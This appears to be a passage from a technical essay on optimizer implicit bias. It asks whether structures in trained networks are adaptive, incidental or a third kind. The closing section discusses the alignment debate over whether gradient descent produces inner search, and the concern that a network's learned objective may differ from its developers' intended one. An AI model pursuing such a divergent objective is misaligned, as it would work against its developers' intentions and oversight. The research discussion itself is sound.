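Researchers who find an unexpected structure in a trained network often ask whether it is adaptive or incidental. This conflates two questions that can have different answers. The first is about *origin*, or why training produced this structure and not an alternative with the same loss. The second is about *reliance*, or whether the finished network needs the structure to perform as well as it does. A structure is *load-bearing* if removing it from the finished network damages performance.

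In the two-weight model, sign descent's update rule makes the weights equal. The model relies on both weights but not on their being equal. Calling the equal weights "incidental" could mean that the loss didn't require them to be equal, which is true, or that the model doesn't use them, which is false.

Evidence that a model relies on a component can also mislead. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra discusses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Researchers found in 2019 that removing these heads hurt the model more than removing others, but Saphra notes that even vestigial heads could have this effect if other parts had come to depend on them. Across 25 models trained with different seeds, those with stronger grammatical heads had neither lower loss nor better grammar. Only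 when Saphra and her colleagues prevented the heads from forming, and the model's grammar remained poor, did it become clear that the heads were important.

Even that experiment doesn't show why training produced these heads instead of some other structure that would have reached the same loss.

### The case for "adaptive"

On the adaptive view, a structure arose because it is useful. Since the alternatives have the same training loss, it must be useful in some other way, such as by improving predictions on new data. Optimizers often favour large margins, small norms or low sharpness, and researchers have linked all three to better generalization.

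People also choose between optimizers. If a laboratory tries several and keeps the one whose networks predict best on new data, it indirectly favours whatever internal structure produces those predictions. This is selection in the ordinary sense, unlike a single training run, because there are competing variants and people copy the successful ones.

The strongest objection is that people may choose an optimizer for one effect and get its others as well. Dragutinović and colleagues report that Muon became popular through a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and that developers have since used it for models such as DeepSeek-V4. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* speed, which led to selection *of* Muon's other effects.

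Muon's parallel learning, however, is more than a side effect, because it helps make Muon fast. People who chose Muon for its speed therefore also selected for parallel learning, but not for the memorized pairs it produced in the routing task.

What developers measured when they chose a setting also matters. They often tune weight decay on held-out data, which comes closer to selecting for generalization. But in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, decay in the attention layers barely changed perplexity, which gives little reason to think anyone chose weight decay for its effect on attention.

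The argument from margins and norms has a similar gap. An optimizer can favour a property for reasons other than its usefulness, even if the property is often useful. Zhao warns that implicit regularization, another name for implicit bias, does not guarantee good generalization. Lyu and colleagues built a dataset on which a larger margin makes predictions worse, and gradient descent still enlarges the margin there.

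### The case for "incidental"

The best evidence that a structure is incidental is a network that performs equally well without it. The transformers trained with SOAP provide this evidence for strong outliers on the coordinate axes.

But a particular transformer may still need its outliers, as the damage from removing them shows. An equally good alternative without outliers therefore shows that the task doesn't require them, but we can only find out whether a trained network depends on them by testing that network.

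"Incidental" also suggests that the outliers are accidental, but they are only partly so. Chance seems to determine which channels become large, but it doesn't explain why large values keep appearing on the axes, or why they weaken when the optimizer no longer treats the axes differently from other directions.

### A preference that is neither useful nor accidental

Biased gene conversion, which spreads G and C even when they don't help their carriers, suggests a third category. By analogy, a structure in a network belongs to the third category if it meets three conditions:

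- It recurs across random seeds.
- Changing the training procedure changes it in a predictable way.
- Networks with and without it can reach the same loss.

In a model with the loss ½(xy − 1)², large steps make the two weights, x and y, more equal, whichever starts larger. The model computes the same function at balanced and unbalanced minima, so the loss doesn't explain this change.

Not every case is this clear. All these optimizers compute their steps from the gradient of the loss, so the loss always influences the path. In the routing task, the finished networks have the same loss, but gradient descent reached the common code because that code lowered the loss faster during training. One could reasonably call this a weak form of adaptation.

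A more general objection to the third category is that perhaps we can write an optimizer's preference for some solutions over others as an extra term in the objective. The structure would then be the best solution to a slightly different problem, and the third category would become part of the adaptive one.

### When the preference can be written down

The objection holds in some cases. For example, gradient descent on a linear model whose weights start at zero finds the shortest solution, just as a vanishing penalty on length would.

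Cohen and colleagues show that the changing sharpness penalty in the central flow is equivalent to a fixed limit on sharpness. For example, suppose the gradient of the loss is (3, −1) and the gradient of the sharpness is (0, 1). Descending the loss alone would move the weights along (−3, 1), which raises the sharpness. The penalty adds (0, 1) to the gradient, so the weights move along (−3, 0) instead and the sharpness stays at its limit.

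Xie and Li prove that AdamW caps the size of each weight at 1/λ. They first prove the corresponding result for normalized steepest descent under any norm, which covers idealized Muon with weight decay. For Muon, the cap applies to the largest singular value.

Neither constraint fully determines the solution. In the model with the product xy, a range of minima lies within the sharpness limit. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.5, the cap is 2, and every solution from (1.5, 2) to (2, 1) satisfies the KKT conditions because the gradient there is zero. The constraint alone doesn't explain why sign descent with decay ends at (5/3, 5/3).

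The extra term can also differ between optimizers. Jacobs and Burkholz derive one for a simplified version of Muon with strong gradient noise. In a restricted model where each direction develops separately, this optimizer acts as if it penalized the sum of the coefficients' sizes raised to the power 1 + 1/L, where L is the number of layers. With two layers, the power is 1.5. For gradient descent it is 1, which favours sparse solutions more strongly, so the penalty in this model reflects the optimizer at least as much as the task.

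In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the implicit penalty in training when nobody can derive it. They assume that the trained weights exactly minimize the sum of the loss and this unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient.

In the two-weight model, for example, training with a penalty of ½λ(a² + b²) and λ = 1 ends at (a, b) = (1.67, 0.83). The output is then 4.17 instead of the target 5, so the gradient of the loss is −0.83 × (2, 1) = (−1.67, −0.83). The gradient of the penalty is λ × (1.67, 0.83), so the two gradients cancel only if λ = 1.

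Rudoler and colleagues used the method to recover known penalties and the squared-weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They also applied it to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. One can test a fitted penalty by removing the training feature it represents, retraining with the penalty instead, and checking whether the weights come out the same. Rudoler and colleagues warn that a good fit to the gradients doesn't establish that the weights will match, and that matching weights wouldn't mean the original training used the penalty.

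The method also misses the preferences that matter most here. Unpenalized gradient descent ends at (2, 1), where the gradient of the loss is zero, so fitting a penalty on squared length gives λ = 0 even though gradient descent reached the shortest solution. Rudoler and colleagues have another version that compares each step with the gradient, but full-batch gradient descent follows the gradient exactly, so this version also detects no preference.

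### When no such function exists

For some networks, no function of the weights can describe the preference. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove this for a single ReLU unit with three or more inputs, trained from zero with infinitely small steps. Their proof uses three training examples:

| Input | Right answer |
| --- | --- |
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
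| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

Whatever the value of γ, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for every s ≤ 0. The shortest of these solutions has s = 0. When γ is positive, gradient descent misses it:

1. The first two examples initially push the second weight up, so the unit gives a positive output on the third example.
2. The right answer there is 0, so the third example pushes both the second and third weights down.
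3. The second weight later falls towards −1. The unit's output on the third example becomes zero, its gradient vanishes, and the third weight stays wherever it has got to.

Training ends at s = 0 for γ = 0, at about −0.04 for γ = 1 and at about −0.21 for γ = 5. Suppose some function R of the weights is always lowest, among all the perfect fits, at the point where training ends. The solutions with s = 0 and s = −0.04 both fit the data for γ = 0 and for γ = 1, but training reaches a different one in each case, so R must be equally low at both. Rotating or rescaling the data does the same to the solutions, and Vardi and Shamir use this to extend the equality to all nonzero weights. R is then constant over those weights and can't distinguish one perfect fit from another.

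The result rules out only an exact description. Vardi and Shamir also prove that the solution training reaches has at most twice the smallest possible norm, so a small norm remains a useful rough guide. For a network with one hidden ReLU unit, they find that R can express only a preference for balance between the two layers. That proof relies on an assumption about where training ends, which they support with experiments.

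*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. In its basic example, every point (α, 1) with α ≥ 0 has zero loss, and the nearest one to the origin is (0, 1). But the slope of the loss initially pushes gradient descent to the right, and with very small steps gradient descent ends near (0.19, 1). On a different loss that is also zero at all these points, gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1). A preference that didn't depend on the problem would have to rank the two end points equally, and by varying such examples Dauber and colleagues rule out every reasonable function of the weights as such a preference.

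Dauber and colleagues then let the function depend on the distribution the data comes from, but not on the particular sample. They construct a problem in which two equally likely samples lead SGD to distant solutions that fit both samples equally well. This rules out *strongly convex* functions, such as squared length, because they can't be near their lowest value at two distant points. Other functions remain possible, but in a related problem none of them narrows the solutions enough to explain why SGD generalizes. Dauber and colleagues accept that some implicit bias always exists.

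| Result | What it assumes | Can a function describe the preference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central flow | full batches, smooth networks, an informal derivation | yes, as a limit on sharpness |
| AdamW's cap | full batches, convergence, β₁ ≤ β₂ | yes, as a limit on the largest weight |
| Vardi and Shamir | one ReLU unit, squared loss, infinitely small steps | not exactly, if it depends only on the weights |
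| Dauber and colleagues | specially built convex problems | not if it must be the same for every problem |

Any optimizer's bias can be written as an extra term in the loss if that term can depend on the whole training set. In a footnote, Vardi and Shamir construct one that is 0 at the weights training returns and 1 at all others. Their term doesn't explain the bias, because we have to run training to find out what the term is. If the term has to be a simple function of the weights, it exists only for some optimizers and models.

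An extra loss term that accurately describes training doesn't show that the resulting structure is adaptive. Treating biased gene conversion as a fitness advantage for G can correctly predict the next generation, even though carriers of G have no more offspring than anyone else. Similarly, a sharpness penalty can accurately describe gradient descent even though low sharpness arises because larger curvature would make the steps unstable.

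### Five cases

The table sorts five structures from earlier sections, counting only error on the training data as the loss.

| Structure | Origin | Does the finished network rely on it? | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier features in modular addition | disputed: a larger margin or faster early growth | yes, the waves produce the scores | whether single-frequency waves form before or after the network fits the data |
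| Outliers on coordinate axes | third category: Adam's separate step size for each weight | on the large values, yes; on their alignment, probably not | a comparison with SGD in a large language model |
| Low-rank attention | third category if decay belongs to the optimizer | unknown | the effect of restoring the lost directions |
| Common code in the routing task | mixed: shared directions grow faster under gradient descent | yes, every answer passes through its four directions | tests with nonlinear networks and full Muon |
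| Balanced weights at the stability limit | third category: oscillations shrink the difference | no, unbalanced weights can give the same output | how far deep networks balance in the same way |

Where a property of a trained network comes from doesn't determine whether the network relies on it. Outliers and balanced weights both result from how the optimizer takes its steps, but of the two, the network relies only on the outliers.

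The Fourier features are the best candidate for an adaptive structure, because they let the network generalize to unseen pairs. Their origin is uncertain, since explanations based on the margin and on the order of learning both predict them.

The missing test is awkward for low-rank attention because low rank is an absence of directions, which can't be removed. Researchers would have to add weak directions back to the attention weights and see whether performance suffers. Models trained with and without weight decay have nearly equal perplexity, which suggests that low rank isn't necessary, but this doesn't show whether a model trained with decay has come to depend on it.

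### What good performance implies about structure

The difference between origin and usefulness matters for selection theorems, which *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes as results about what the best-performing agents look like in a given class of environments. In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme to find more of them. The best-known examples are coherence theorems, which show that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose bets never add up to a sure loss acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Wentworth hopes to use similar theorems to learn what form the goals and world models of trained AI systems take.

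A theorem that assumes only low training loss can establish only what all low-loss networks have in common, and equally good networks can have different internals. In the routing task, for example, a network can perform perfectly on the 14 training pairs with either a common code or separate memories.

A defender of the programme can reply that a richer environment narrows the possibilities. Separate memories fail on the other 35 pairs, so good performance on all 49 would rule them out. This reply is strong for structures that affect behaviour, but it doesn't help with structures such as outliers on the axes, because rotating a suitable transformer removes the alignment without changing any output. However, Wentworth's programme concerns broader properties, such as whether a network contains a world model, and rotating the network doesn't remove a world model.

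A selection theorem can also include the training preference among its assumptions. Morwani and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes that the network has the largest possible margin. With this assumption, the theorem can specify what every active unit computes. Assuming only good performance would not be enough for this. But the conclusion holds only for training procedures that produce such a margin.

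### The dispute over inner search

A similar gap appears in the debate over whether training produces networks that perform *search*, meaning that they consider possible plans and choose the one that scores best on some objective. This worries researchers because the network's objective might differ from the one its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 report, argues that training should favour search because it tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure with a simple objective can be much more compact than a list of responses to every situation. Wentworth has made a stronger version of this argument.

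*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* rejects the argument that selection for compactness leads to search. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, but a short program may be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so computation used for search can't be used to improve a direct response. According to the essay, gradient descent selects whatever works best within that limit, with little or no selection for short descriptions. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search may be the only good method.

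Wentworth replied that search needn't mean checking many plans one by one. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using general rules of thumb, and Wentworth counts this as search because it works on many problems. The essay's author would call this approach "not very search-like", so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means.

The other part is about which functions gradient descent tends to find. One commenter argued that behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. This resembles the counting argument about random networks. The author answered that gradient descent tends to find functions with a small norm, which isn't the same as having a short description.

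Both sides assume more than the evidence supports. Gradient descent doesn't always keep norms small, since in Razin and Cohen's matrix problem every norm grows without limit. The routing task gives some support to the claim that training favours compact solutions, because gradient descent found a common code instead of separate memories. But spectral descent fitted the same data with the less compact solution. Neither network performed search, so the experiment tests only the assumption about compactness. That assumption held for only one of the two optimizers, so anyone arguing about what training selects for has to specify the update rule.
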